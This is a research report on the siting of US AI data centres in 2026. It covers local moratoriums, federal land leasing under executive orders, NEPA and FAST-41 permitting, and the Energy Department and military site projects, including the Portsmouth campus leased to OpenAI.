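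**Electricity bills and emissions.** Oracle executive Pitcock (2026) defended the original gas plants in *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*, arguing that a campus with its own power could not raise residents' bills. That argument would no longer hold if Oracle turned to the grid. Oracle also promised to pay all of the campus's energy costs. Opponents object to the greenhouse gases and doubt Oracle's plan to buy renewable energy, which may not supply the campus directly.

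The developers argue that delay is expensive and that the United States needs the computing capacity. Opponents reply that the developers caused their own emergency by building before they had approval for the power supply. After one ruling, New Energy Economy's director said, "Project Jupiter chose its technology, chose its schedule" (Bowling 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). Opponents also fear that the state will find it hard to refuse power to buildings that are already standing.

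### How common bans and moratoriums are

Some local governments have paused all proposed data centres instead of judging each one separately. A moratorium suspends new permits for a set period, often so that officials can study the effects and write rules, while a ban has no end date.

By April 2026 legislators in at least 12 states had filed moratorium bills, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Maine's legislature passed one, LD 307, which would have been the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it that month. New York has since adopted a moratorium. Other states have been reluctant to follow, but by August at least one city or county in most of them had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Lordstown, Ohio, a village where SoftBank had announced a Stargate site, moved to ban new data centres. By October there were more than 300 local moratoriums.

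In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Pew Research Center found in July and August that 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Both figures appear in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026). Most Gallup respondents presumably had no specific proposal nearby whose tax payments and noise they could weigh, so the 71% does not predict how a particular county will vote.

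### How much the bans hold up

SemiAnalysis argues that moratoriums rarely stop serious projects. In October 2026, its analyst Maya Barkin compared local moratoriums with individual projects. About 21 GW of planned data centres were in areas with a moratorium, but she expected delays to only three projects totalling about 2.3 GW, or 11% of that capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. By comparison, SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW to come online nationwide in 2027.

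Most of the moratoriums covered the wrong area, came too late or ended too soon to block a project. A county's moratorium may not apply inside city limits or to a project that already has its permits, and it may expire before a developer needs to apply. Many of the places that adopted moratoriums also had little data centre development to stop. Four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centres, and Maine had less than 5 MW planned.

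The analysis leaves out a pause by the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. This omission could matter because Texas has some of the country's largest planned campuses. The count also covers only delays caused by local moratoriums, so it would exclude Jupiter's delay, which came from an air permit and a pipeline.

According to 정, the Financial Times cited a regulatory data firm's broader count of at least 47 large US projects delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026. The firm looked only at large projects, so the total for projects of all sizes is probably higher. However, the 47 include projects held up for any reason, and the article also lists power shortages and financing as causes, so neither this count nor the count of three shows how many projects local opposition stopped.

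SemiAnalysis accepts that opposition often ends proposals early, citing Compass's withdrawal in Prince William County, Virginia, and refused rezonings in Georgia. But it says that nearly all such projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement. This defence is weaker than it seems, because few developers would order turbines for land they might not be allowed to build on. A refused rezoning therefore tends to stop a project before it can meet SemiAnalysis's test of a serious one. Some of those projects would have failed anyway, and others probably moved to counties with less opposition.

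Wealthy companies are also vulnerable to delay. Local permitting delays have made the future of a Microsoft project in Michigan uncertain, according to Utility Dive. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project but can delay it by enough months to make it miss its deadlines.

Local moratoriums have delayed little of the data centre capacity due in the next year or so. They could have more effect on projects planned for 2028 and later, many of which still need their first local vote. A one-year moratorium also gives a county time to write permanent rules.

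## The federal rules for putting data centres on government land

A developer who leases federal land can usually avoid a local rezoning vote, because the agency that manages the land decides how companies may use it. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer land for AI data centres, and President Trump did the same that July. An executive order cannot change the statutes on leasing, pollution and environmental review, so developers on federal land still have to comply with those statutes.

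### What the two orders told agencies to do

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It gave the Defense and Energy departments about six weeks to each identify at least three sites for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could train a model matching the state of the art. The departments were to invite bids by the end of March and announce winners by the end of June. The winners would aim to start building by 1 January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

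The Interior Department's supporting role was to find public land where companies could build clean power plants for the data centres, and to designate at least five zones for geothermal energy.

Under the order, winning companies could own their buildings, but agencies were to attach conditions to the leases. Tenants had to obtain enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. They had to pay fair market value for the land and cover the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission and eventual decommissioning. They also had to follow federal security standards and work with the government to evaluate the risks of AI models at the site.

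President Trump revoked all of Biden's order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order kept the policy of leasing federal land to AI companies but dropped Biden's lease conditions, including those on clean power and model evaluation. It set no deadline for choosing sites and no minimum number of sites. The Energy and Interior departments must consult industry and then "offer appropriate authorizations" at the sites they identify. The Defense Department must hold competitions for its leases, but only when its secretary considers leasing "necessary or desirable". Interior can now offer public land for the data centres themselves as well as for their power plants.

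### Which projects qualify

The July order offers its help to "Qualifying Projects". A project needs to meet only one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 MW of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of Defense, Interior, Commerce or Energy has designated it.

The order defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI, so any project that fits the definition also meets the second test. The $500 million test therefore makes little difference for data centres. Based on Vantage's figures for Shackelford, even a 100 MW data centre would cost over $1 billion, excluding the computers.

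The spending test matters more for supporting projects, which can qualify on their own. These include power lines, gas pipelines, chip factories and power equipment. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar.

### What changes when the landlord is federal

| Question | Private land | Federal land |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the buildings? | Usually the developer | Usually the developer during the lease, which also settles what happens at the end |
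| Who inspects? | Mainly regulators, lenders and tenants | The same parties, plus the agency as landlord |
| Does local zoning apply? | Yes, where the local government has zoning powers | Not to the agency, and often not to its tenant |
| Does property tax apply? | Yes, unless the local government abates it | Not to the government's land, but usually to the tenant's buildings or lease |
| Who pays for cleanup? | Owners and polluters, as contracts and pollution law divide the cost | The government for its own past contamination, the tenant for any it adds |
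| Does NEPA apply? | Only if the project needs a federal decision, such as a permit | Normally, because the lease is itself a federal decision |

*Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Perkins Coie, describes recent Army leases with terms of up to 50 years. The developer finances, builds and operates the data centre, while the Army keeps the right to inspect it. The developer must restore the land when the lease ends. Private ground leases usually demand less inspection and restoration. Federal agreements also require more paperwork, and a false statement in it can lead to fraud penalties or a ban on government contracts.

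The developer must also produce a report on the property's environmental condition. This matters for cleanup because, without a record of what was in the soil before the tenant arrived, the two sides could later dispute who caused the contamination.

The Constitution generally prevents a county from zoning a federal agency's land, but whether the county can zone a private tenant's project there depends on the site and the lease. In a 1987 case about a mine in a national forest, the US Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a private company on federal land. The court assumed, without deciding, that the state could not dictate how the land was used. A data centre developer on federal land may therefore avoid a rezoning vote but still need a state air permit, the approval that has delayed Project Jupiter. In his order, Biden assumed that state air permits would still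 be needed and told the EPA to work with state and local air regulators on the federal sites.

Local governments can't tax federal land, but 10 U.S.C. 2667, the statute behind most military leases, expressly lets them tax the tenant's interest in it. Most of the value of a large AI data centre is in its buildings and computers, so a county may lose little revenue from the land's exemption. It could lose far more from state exemptions for data centre equipment.

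### When a lease needs environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. An environmental assessment is a shorter study that determines whether the effects could be significant. If they could, the agency prepares a full environmental impact statement. Since 2023, the law has generally allowed one year for an assessment and two for a statement.

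Leasing land for a gigawatt campus would normally require one of these studies, even if the company paid for everything. Under NEPA, an agency can approve a harmful project after studying the harm. But opponents can sue over an inadequate study, and a court can suspend or cancel the approval.

Many private sites avoid this review. A federal permit to fill wetlands is a common reason for needing it, but a court ruling narrowed the range of waters that the Clean Water Act protects. Willson (2026) reported in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that data centres were getting through federal permitting faster as a result.

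The rules changed again on 3 December 2026, when Trump signed a new permitting law (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). According to Liu, Thornton and Stock's *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (2026), it tightens the deadlines for environmental reviews and gives developers more protection from lawsuits. The law could speed up the power lines that data centres need, but it will do less for data centres on private land, where state and local governments grant most approvals.

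### The exclusions meant to shorten the review

A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that an agency has found does not normally have significant environmental effects. If a project fits one and has no unusual features, the agency can skip both kinds of study.

Trump's order gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help data centres, and told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to coordinate new ones. It also told agencies to presume that loans, grants or other aid covering less than half of a project's cost do not give them enough control to require a NEPA review. A $4 billion federal loan for a $10 billion campus would qualify for this presumption. The presumption applies to financing, so a lease of federal land could still require a review.

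The Department of Energy rewrote its NEPA procedures in mid-2025, moving most of them out of regulation and into guidance, which it can revise more easily, but it kept its existing exclusions in the regulations (Department of Energy, 2025). It has since added several more exclusions, including one for advanced nuclear reactors in February 2026 (Department of Energy, *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (February 2026)*, 2026). That exclusion could shorten the review of a reactor built to power a data centre, but the data centre would still need its own review or exclusion.

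In July 2026 the Department of Energy adopted a Coast Guard exclusion for new construction, described in *DOE Adoption of U.S. Coast Guard CX L14 (July 13, 2026)* (2026). To use it, a project must be on heavily developed or previously disturbed land and substantially comply with local zoning. It must not bring many more vehicles to the facility, and its scale must match nearby buildings. A small computing hall inside an existing laboratory might meet these conditions. A gigawatt campus with its own power plant would probably be too large.

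Even a project with an exclusion must comply with other federal laws, such as those on endangered species and historic sites. The environmental group CATF (2025) told the department that its weaker requirements for consulting communities would probably provoke a backlash and cause delays.

### How FAST-41 works

FAST-41 is a federal programme that coordinates the permits for large projects and publishes their timetables. It takes its name from Title 41 of a 2015 transport law, which created the Permitting Council to run it. *Public Law 117–173* (2022) added AI and data storage to the eligible sectors.

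Any company or public body seeking federal approval for an eligible project may apply for FAST-41 coverage. Under the usual route, the project must be subject to NEPA, be likely to cost more than $200 million, and not qualify for abbreviated reviews, according to the Permitting Council's *FAST-41 Covered Project Eligibility*. The Council can also accept a complex project that is subject to NEPA but does not meet the other conditions. Tribes have a separate route for projects on their own land.

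The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Permitting process improvement*, sets out these steps:

1. The sponsor submits a notice that describes the project, the federal approvals it expects to need and its ability to build.
2. Within 14 days, the Council posts the project on its public Permitting Dashboard, unless officials decide that it does not qualify. The sponsor can contest a refusal.
3. Within 21 days of the posting deadline, the lead agency lists every government body likely to have a role and invites the federal ones to take part.
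4. Within 60 days of the same deadline, the lead agency sets a timetable with a date for each federal review and permit.
5. If an agency misses a date, it must publish the reason, propose a new date and report on progress every month.

A sponsor should have a full timetable about 74 days after applying. Extensions normally cannot add more than half the original schedule, so a two-year timetable could slip by up to a year. The White House budget office can allow longer extensions but must explain why to Congress.

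Agencies must publicly post or link to the sponsor's notice, major decisions, public meetings and related lawsuits, usually within five business days. They must also post the permit applications where practicable, or explain how to obtain them.

FAST-41 coverage does not change any environmental law or guarantee approval. State permits stay outside the timetable unless the state opts in, so FAST-41 alone would not have put a deadline on New Mexico's air permit for Project Jupiter. The Permitting Council's *FAST-41 Program* reports that participating projects get final decisions nearly 18 months faster than others. Some of that difference could arise because sponsors choose whether to take part, and those who do may have better-prepared projects.

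Trump's order also used a weaker status, the "transparency project". The Council can post such a project on the Dashboard without accepting it into the full programme. The project gets a public schedule, but the agencies are not accountable for meeting it, according to the consultancy ESA's *President Trump Targets Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Deployment in Recent Executive Actions* (2025).

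The order's two kinds of help, categorical exclusions and FAST-41 coverage, can conflict. *Guidance to Federal Agencies Regarding the Implementation of FAST-41* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget and the Council on Environmental Quality, rules out the usual route to FAST-41 when all of a project's reviews and permits are abbreviated, and categorical exclusions count as abbreviated reviews. A data centre that won exclusions for everything could therefore lose that route. Trump's order told the Permitting Council to consider its discretionary route for projects that do not meet the usual conditions.

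A data centre does not have to be on federal land to qualify for FAST-41. In April 2026 the Permitting Council (2026) accepted its first data centre project, an expansion of a QTS campus near Richmond, Virginia, that already had four buildings running. The project qualified because it needed a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. QTS expected to start construction by January 2028.

The Permitting Council's *Current FAST-41 Covered Projects* lists only one other data centre, SB Energy's planned campus beside the Energy Department's Portsmouth site in Ohio. Data centres remain a tiny part of the programme. According to the council, it handled 85 active projects in fiscal 2025, and 42 of the 62 new ones that year were mines.

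### The case for federal land

Supporters of federal sites point to large parcels, existing power lines, security and the convenience of a single landlord. When the Department of Energy chose its first four sites, it called them "uniquely positioned" to host data centres and power plants.

Developers usually find it harder to get power than land. A large federal parcel saves a developer from negotiating with many owners, but developers have also found large private sites, as at Shackelford and in Louisiana. The Council lists even the Portsmouth campus as standing on 2,700 acres of private land.

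**Existing transmission** could be a much bigger advantage, since some federal sites once housed industrial plants that used enormous amounts of electricity. But a line built for an old plant may no longer have spare capacity. Biden's order told the Energy Department to collect data on unused grid capacity near possible sites, which suggests the department did not yet know how much was available. Without spare capacity, a developer faces the same long wait for a connection as on private land, because a federal lease does not usually move the developer up the utility's queue.

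The guards and fences already at many military and nuclear sites would make a data centre there harder to break into, but they would not stop someone from stealing an AI model over a network. Biden's order required tenants to meet standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. Trump's order has no equivalent list, so protection now depends more on each lease and on the company's own precautions.

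Dealing with a single landlord on federal land simplifies buying or leasing a site more than it simplifies getting approvals. Before leasing, the Energy Department must consider its own need for the property, existing land-use plans, contamination, and the interests of the local community and tribes. The data centre and its power plant then need their own permits. Doran and colleagues conclude that developing federal land might be too slow to keep up with the rapid growth of data centres.

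Federal land has the clearest advantage over private land where local voters oppose data centres. In November 2026, voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict or pause data centres, including at least 17 total bans, according to Liu and colleagues. A developer could potentially build on a federal site despite such a ban.

### The case against federal land

Some of the Energy Department's available land lies within or beside old nuclear sites. Digging foundations there can expose polluted soil, and developers may find it hard to borrow against land with uncertain cleanup costs. Trump's order also told the EPA to identify polluted sites for data centres and speed up their reuse. Supporters say that reusing damaged land spares farms and forests. That argument is reasonable for clean parcels within a larger contaminated site, provided the lease makes clear who pays if workers find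 contamination.

Leasing federal land normally triggers a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which a private site can avoid if it needs no federal permit. Exclusions, FAST-41 and the December law reduce this disadvantage but do not remove it. Approving a project too quickly also carries a legal risk, as a recent approval in Nevada shows.

On 26 June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved its first data centre on public land, a 167 MW project outside Boulder City. It had already approved a 19 MW solar farm there and judged the new project "substantially the same". This let it reuse the old review without a public comment period, according to Groetzinger (2026), in *Data Center Doug wants to “manufacture intelligence” on your public lands*. Two environmental groups have sued. Groetzinger works for a conservation group that opposes the policy, but the two projects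 do differ greatly. The solar farm would have supplied electricity, while the data centre could use almost nine times the farm's peak output.

Local governments and residents have less say under the federal rules. Boulder City's government says it learned of the change from the developer, and it has voted to appeal. The Interior Department defended the project as an example of how public land can support the country's technology and economic growth. Residents elsewhere may still get a hearing on a state air or water permit, but those hearings cannot decide whether a data centre should be on the site. Critics of the December law fear that it will also lock in the administration's decisions on federal land (Lavelle, 2026, *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*).

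The public's return from leasing this land is uncertain. Biden's order required tenants to pay fair market value, but Trump's does not mention rent. Statutes still require fair value for most military leases and for most commercial rights of way on BLM land. However, the military can accept payment in kind, such as building work or backup power for a base, which is harder for the public to value.

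Even a high rent would be small compared with the data centre's revenue. At $10,000 an acre per year, for example, a developer would pay the government $10 million a year for a 1,000-acre site. Cleanview estimates that a data centre earns about that much a year from each megawatt of capacity, and a campus might have 1,000 megawatts.

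## Energy Department sites

In April 2025 the Department of Energy listed 16 candidate sites for data centres, mostly national laboratories and nuclear facilities, and asked companies how they might use them. It hoped to have data centres running there by the end of 2027. On 24 July, the day after Trump signed his order on data centres, the department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

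The department's largest announced project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio, that was on the list of 16, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. Portsmouth is not one of the four sites above, and most of the project now looks likely to be built on private land nearby.

### What the department asked for and offered

The department invited proposals for each of the four sites separately. It issued the requests for Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River in September 2025 (Nuclear News, *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers*, 2025) and the one for Paducah on 4 November (Barber, *Paducah data center solicitation issued by DOE*, 2025).

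| Site | Land on offer | Proposals due | Developer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | About 44,000 acres | 7 November 2025 | Unclear |
| Oak Ridge | Two areas, one at a technology park and one beside the national laboratory | 1 December 2025 | Unclear |
| Savannah River | 3,103 acres in ten tracts | 5 December 2025 | Unclear |
| Paducah | Up to 700 acres | 30 January 2026 | Brookfield and NextEra Energy |

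The department expected to announce its choice for the Idaho site by 19 December 2025, according to Mondaq. It is unclear whether the department has since chosen anyone for Idaho, Oak Ridge or Savannah River. When it announced the Paducah project in July 2026, it cited Portsmouth as the model and didn't mention those three sites, which is only weak evidence that they were further behind.

Power, not acreage, limits how much computing the sites could support. Vantage plans about 1.2 MW of IT power per acre at Shackelford. At that density, Idaho's 44,000 acres could hold about 50 GW, more than three times the total in Epoch AI's database. The department made bidders responsible for finding power and securing grid connections, as well as building, operating and eventually decommissioning the whole project. OpenAI's request for sites had instead required site owners to show how power would reach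 the land.

The department said it would judge proposals on their technological readiness, finances and permitting plans. At Savannah River it wanted a data centre powered by a small modular reactor, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Feds share more data on Savannah River SMR, data center solicitation* (2025). No company has yet run such a reactor commercially in the United States, so a bidder there would have had to rely on an unproven power source or propose a different source for the early years.

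### What a lease gives the developer

The Department of Energy's Oak Ridge request, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), came with a draft ground lease. In a ground lease, the tenant rents only the land and puts up its own buildings.

The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2025), signed on 17 November, proposes leasing 189 acres at Portsmouth, mainly under the Hall Amendment. This law covers land that the department does not currently need at a site that is closing or changing its use. The initial term is limited to ten years, but the lease can include an option to renew for longer if the energy secretary finds that this would serve national security or the public interest. The department can accept rent below market value, and the tenant can pay partly in services such as maintaining the property.

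The ten-year limit matters for financing, because a lender who expects repayment over 20 years needs to know that the tenant can stay that long. Lenders also worry about old contamination. For the Portsmouth lease, the department cited a regulation, 10 CFR Part 770, that allows it to protect a tenant against claims arising from its own past pollution.

By April 2026 Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC had leased the 189 acres, according to the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026). The company is presumably the "SB Energy-affiliated entity" that the Department of Energy (2026) named as its tenant. The trade directory Baxtel's *SB Energy* dates the lease to February. The lease has several phases, and in Phase 1 the tenant studies the land to determine whether the campus is feasible and what permits and design it would need. The developer therefore has site control,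 but the lease did not settle whether it could build.

The department excluded the lease from further NEPA review, using an exclusion for property transfers. That exclusion applies only if the foreseeable use of the property would not significantly change its environmental effects. The November 2025 form did not mention data centres. In April 2026, when the department also excluded the site assessment, it stated that the land was for AI and cloud data centres. Officials certified both times that they had not split up the project to qualify for an exclusion. An opponent could still argue that they had, since the lease has little purpose without the data centre. The department's best reply would be that neither the lease nor the soil tests involve putting up buildings.

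### Paducah

The investment firm Brookfield is to develop and operate the Paducah campus, and NextEra Energy is to build and own its power supply. The Department of Energy announced the partnership on 29 July 2026 in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*. The companies plan a 1.8 GW campus, 2 GW of grid-connected gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The department put the cost at more than $100 billion, all privately funded.

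The batteries' 2.6 GW is their maximum discharge rate, so it cannot be added to the gas plants' output to give 4.6 GW of lasting supply. The department did not give the batteries' capacity in gigawatt-hours, which determines how long they could discharge at that rate.

Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reported 1.8 GW of "utility capacity" and about 1.2 GW of computing capacity, which is the IT power. The first figure is about 1.5 times the second, slightly above the usual range for peak PUE, so the 1.8 GW may include spare capacity as well as cooling. With 1.2 GW of IT power, the finished campus would be about as large as Colossus 2 is now.

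Several things remained open in July 2026:

- The Kentucky Public Service Commission had not yet approved the power service agreement. Big Rivers Electric Power Corporation is to supply the electricity wholesale, and Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative is to sell it to the campus.
- The department did not name a tenant for the computing capacity.
- NextEra may build its generation "at or near" the campus, so the power plants could end up outside the federal site.
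- The gas plants will need state air permits before construction.

The project has also changed since the department asked for bids. Department of Energy slides for Paducah described three phases of development that included advanced nuclear power. The plan announced in July included gas and batteries instead, which NextEra can build sooner. Even so, the department expects construction to finish in 2031, and Tamborrino said 2032. Both dates are at least four years after the department's original target for operation.

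### The Portsmouth announcement

On 20 March 2026, federal officials and company executives broke ground at Portsmouth for what the Department of Energy called the world's largest AI data centre. The developer is SB Energy, a subsidiary of SoftBank. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a 10 GW data centre "at the Portsmouth Site" and 10 GW of new power generation, 9.2 GW of it from gas. Japan would provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement with the United States. SB Energy would pay $4.2 billion for new transmission with the utility AEP Ohio, and would also pay to speed up the cleanup of the old plant.

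In April the Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) placed the data centre "on leased land" at the site, but the only land the department is known to have leased there is the 189 acres. At Shackelford's density, that area would hold about 220 MW of IT power. Building taller and putting the power plants elsewhere might raise that several times, but could not bring it close to 10 GW.

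The existing transmission at Portsmouth can supply only a small part of the campus. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to run mainly on the existing grid, but the rest needs four new substations and new 765-kilovolt lines, which are among the highest-voltage in the country.

### How the project moved onto private land

Within about three months of the groundbreaking, SB Energy was seeking permits for a 10 GW complex on private land next to the federal site. Its FAST-41 notice, *Portsmouth Data Center*, described several data centre buildings and gas plants on about 2,700 acres. The company wanted help with a US Army Corps of Engineers permit, which it needed because the work would affect streams and wetlands. It did not ask for permitting support from the Energy Department.

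On 28 May, SB Energy had told the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) that the same 10 GW complex would stand on about 1,016 acres of private land. Most of this was farmland north and east of the old plant, according to *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026). The company said it held options to buy the land, but in the FAST-41 notice it referred to private land that it already owned. The two statements may cover different parcels, since the notice described a much larger area.

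SB Energy told Forster that it planned 10 GW in total across the federal and private land, though these filings could be read as proposing 10 GW on each, and that it had not yet decided how to divide the total. A day later, the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) described the project as "redeveloping a DOE site, combined with nearby private land". This was broader than the company's own notice, in which it asked for help only with the private part.

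When SB Energy filed in September to sell shares to the public, its registration statement described 17 data centre buildings with 8,024 MW of IT power, an average of 472 MW each. According to Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, a substantial majority of the buildings would not be on Energy Department property. Baxtel links the 189-acre lease to the first building. If that remains the only one on federal land, about 6% of the campus's IT power would be on department property.

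SB Energy has not fully explained why it chose private land, but the condition of the federal site is a likely reason. Cleanup of radioactive and other contamination there will continue into the next decade, and Forster could not establish how much of the land was ready for building. The farmland next door avoids that problem but, unlike the federal land, is not exempt from property tax.

The private land also caused difficulties. By November SB Energy had cut the area in its Ohio application to less than 500 acres, partly to avoid a cultural site, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026). The company said it had also dropped some parcels because they were not connected to the rest. The change delayed the Army Corps permit, and on 28 September the Permitting Council's director extended the deadline.

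Despite this reduction, SB Energy still plans 10 GW for the campus and says that the application leaves out some of the projects. The federal review also covers only part of the campus. In late November, the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) page listed the project as two data centre buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land. At 472 MW each, two buildings would have 944 MW of IT power, less than an eighth of what OpenAI has agreed to lease.

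### OpenAI's leases and Nvidia's guarantee

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would lease 8 GW at the campus. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centres, and each of the 17 buildings has its own lease. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gave the lease term as ten years, but NVIDIA (2026), a party to the deal, gave it as 20 years.

OpenAI may have leased the whole planned campus, not 80% of it. The 8 GW in its lease is IT power, while the campus's 10 GW probably measures total facility power. The ratio of total to IT power would then be 1.25, a normal peak PUE. A lease of the whole campus would also fit Baxtel's statement that OpenAI signed for all 17 buildings.

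The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. It has also promised $40 million for local projects, in addition to $40 million from SB Energy.

SB Energy needs to borrow heavily before OpenAI pays any rent. As of June 2026 it operated about 2.2 GW of solar and battery projects but no data centres, according to Latitude Media (2026). Its revenue was $138.7 million in the first half of the year. It planned to spend $173 billion on data centres over roughly six years, according to an automated summary of its November filing in Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026). The share sale was expected to raise only $5 billion to $7 billion, and the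 company has considered delaying it until December or next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

Nvidia's guarantee is meant to make that borrowing easier. Nvidia agreed to back leases covering the first 4.25 GW of IT power and capped its total payments at $105 billion, according to its securities filing, as quoted by Universal Asset Owners (2026). It also has an option to take on the other 3.75 GW. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion. In return for the guarantee, the campus will use only Nvidia's chips.

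The $105 billion is the most Nvidia might have to pay if OpenAI defaults, and none of it funds construction. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that it covers defined parts of the rent and power payments, plus a promise about the buildings' remaining value. SB Energy expects about $430 billion from data centre leases on 8.8 GW of IT power, nearly all of it in Ohio. If rent per gigawatt is uniform, the first 4.25 GW would bring in about $208 billion, so the cap is roughly half of that rent.

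The guarantee also takes effect only as each building enters service, between 2028 and 2030. It protects SB Energy's lenders if OpenAI cannot pay for finished buildings, but protects them much less if SB Energy runs out of money, fails to get permits or cannot find enough power to finish.

Critics call such deals circular because a chip maker is supporting its own customer's spending on chips. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose other investors include SoftBank and OpenAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the criticism, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. But if OpenAI fails, Nvidia could lose a major customer and owe money on the guarantee at the same time, probably when weak demand for data centres makes new tenants hard to find.

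### The missing gas plants

Most of the campus depends on power plants that do not yet exist. SB Energy wrote in its FAST-41 notice that the Commerce Department had awarded funding for the gas plants under the trade agreement with Japan. Yet in September the company told investors that nobody had financed, built or contracted for the plants. Both statements may be accurate, because an award can precede a final financing agreement, but the $33.3 billion cannot be assumed to be available yet.

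SB Energy does not expect to own or operate the plants. According to Latitude Media, another SoftBank affiliate is developing them and the US government is to own them. SB Energy is therefore responsible for delivering the data centres but does not fully control their power supply. Latitude Media considers it unlikely that PJM, the regional grid operator, could supply the full load instead, because PJM is already short of capacity.

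Some of the plans have reached state regulators. Salley found applications for a gas plant of up to 1.77 GW, about a fifth of the promised 9.2 GW, and for a 33-mile gas pipeline. Without more gas generation, the first 800 MW could still open on grid power, but OpenAI and SB Energy would have no clear way to power the remaining 7.2 GW.

### What exists at Portsmouth

The March groundbreaking did not start construction of the data centres. In September, the company described the whole 8 GW as "contracted but not yet under construction", according to Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*. The company's filing of 19 November still described it that way, according to Quartr's summary.

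Two days earlier, Forster reported that SB Energy was beginning to grade a limited area where it already had permits and would not disturb any waterways. The company expected to start building the first 800 MW before the end of the year. The report is the strongest evidence of physical work so far, although it relies on a company spokesperson.

| Part of the project | Land | Status in late November 2026 |
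|---|---|---|
| 189-acre lease | Federal | Leased, with the first phase reserved for site assessment |
| Two data centre buildings under FAST-41 | Private, about 1,300 acres | Two of four federal reviews and permits complete |
| First 800 MW | SB Energy has not specified the split | Limited grading beginning, with building due to start by the end of the year |
| All 17 buildings for OpenAI, 8 GW of IT power | Mostly private | Leased to OpenAI but not under construction |
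| 9.2 GW of gas generation | Next to the data centre campus | Planned, with no financing or contracts as of September |

The federal reviews for the two buildings are due to finish on 29 January 2027. SB Energy can start earlier only where it does not need the Army Corps permit.

A 2028 opening for the first phase is plausible. At Abilene, about 15 months passed between land clearing and the first 200 MW. At that pace, work starting at Portsmouth in December 2026 would bring first power in early 2028, though each building is more than twice that size. The later schedule is much harder. To have 4.25 GW in service by 2030, the figure and date assumed in the guarantee, SB Energy would have to add about 3.45 GW in roughly two years after the first phase opens, nearly three times the IT power of Colossus 2 today.

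## Military bases and public land in the West

The military and the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) have also opened federal land to data centres. The military leases parts of its bases. BLM manages about 245 million acres, mostly in 12 western states. It grants rights of way, which let a company use public land for a stated purpose without owning it. By early December 2026, the Army had chosen companies to negotiate with at two bases. BLM had approved one data centre, but an appeals board had put it on hold.

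### How an enhanced use lease works

Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, a military department can lease out land that it hardly uses but wants to keep. An enhanced use lease is a long lease of this kind, in which the tenant develops the land at its own expense. For a data centre, the process usually runs as follows:

1. The Army or Air Force identifies underused land. The Air Force chose its first five bases for their infrastructure, strategic importance and appeal to the market, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*
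2. It publishes a request for proposals. Bidders for those five bases initially had 30 days to respond.
3. It conditionally selects a company for a site.
4. The two sides negotiate the lease, and during this time the government does not negotiate with anyone else for that land. The Army Corps of Engineers handles the talks for the Army.
5. The government carries out the NEPA review. The Air Force says it will do this before it enters into any lease.
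6. The two sides sign the lease, which gives the tenant site control.

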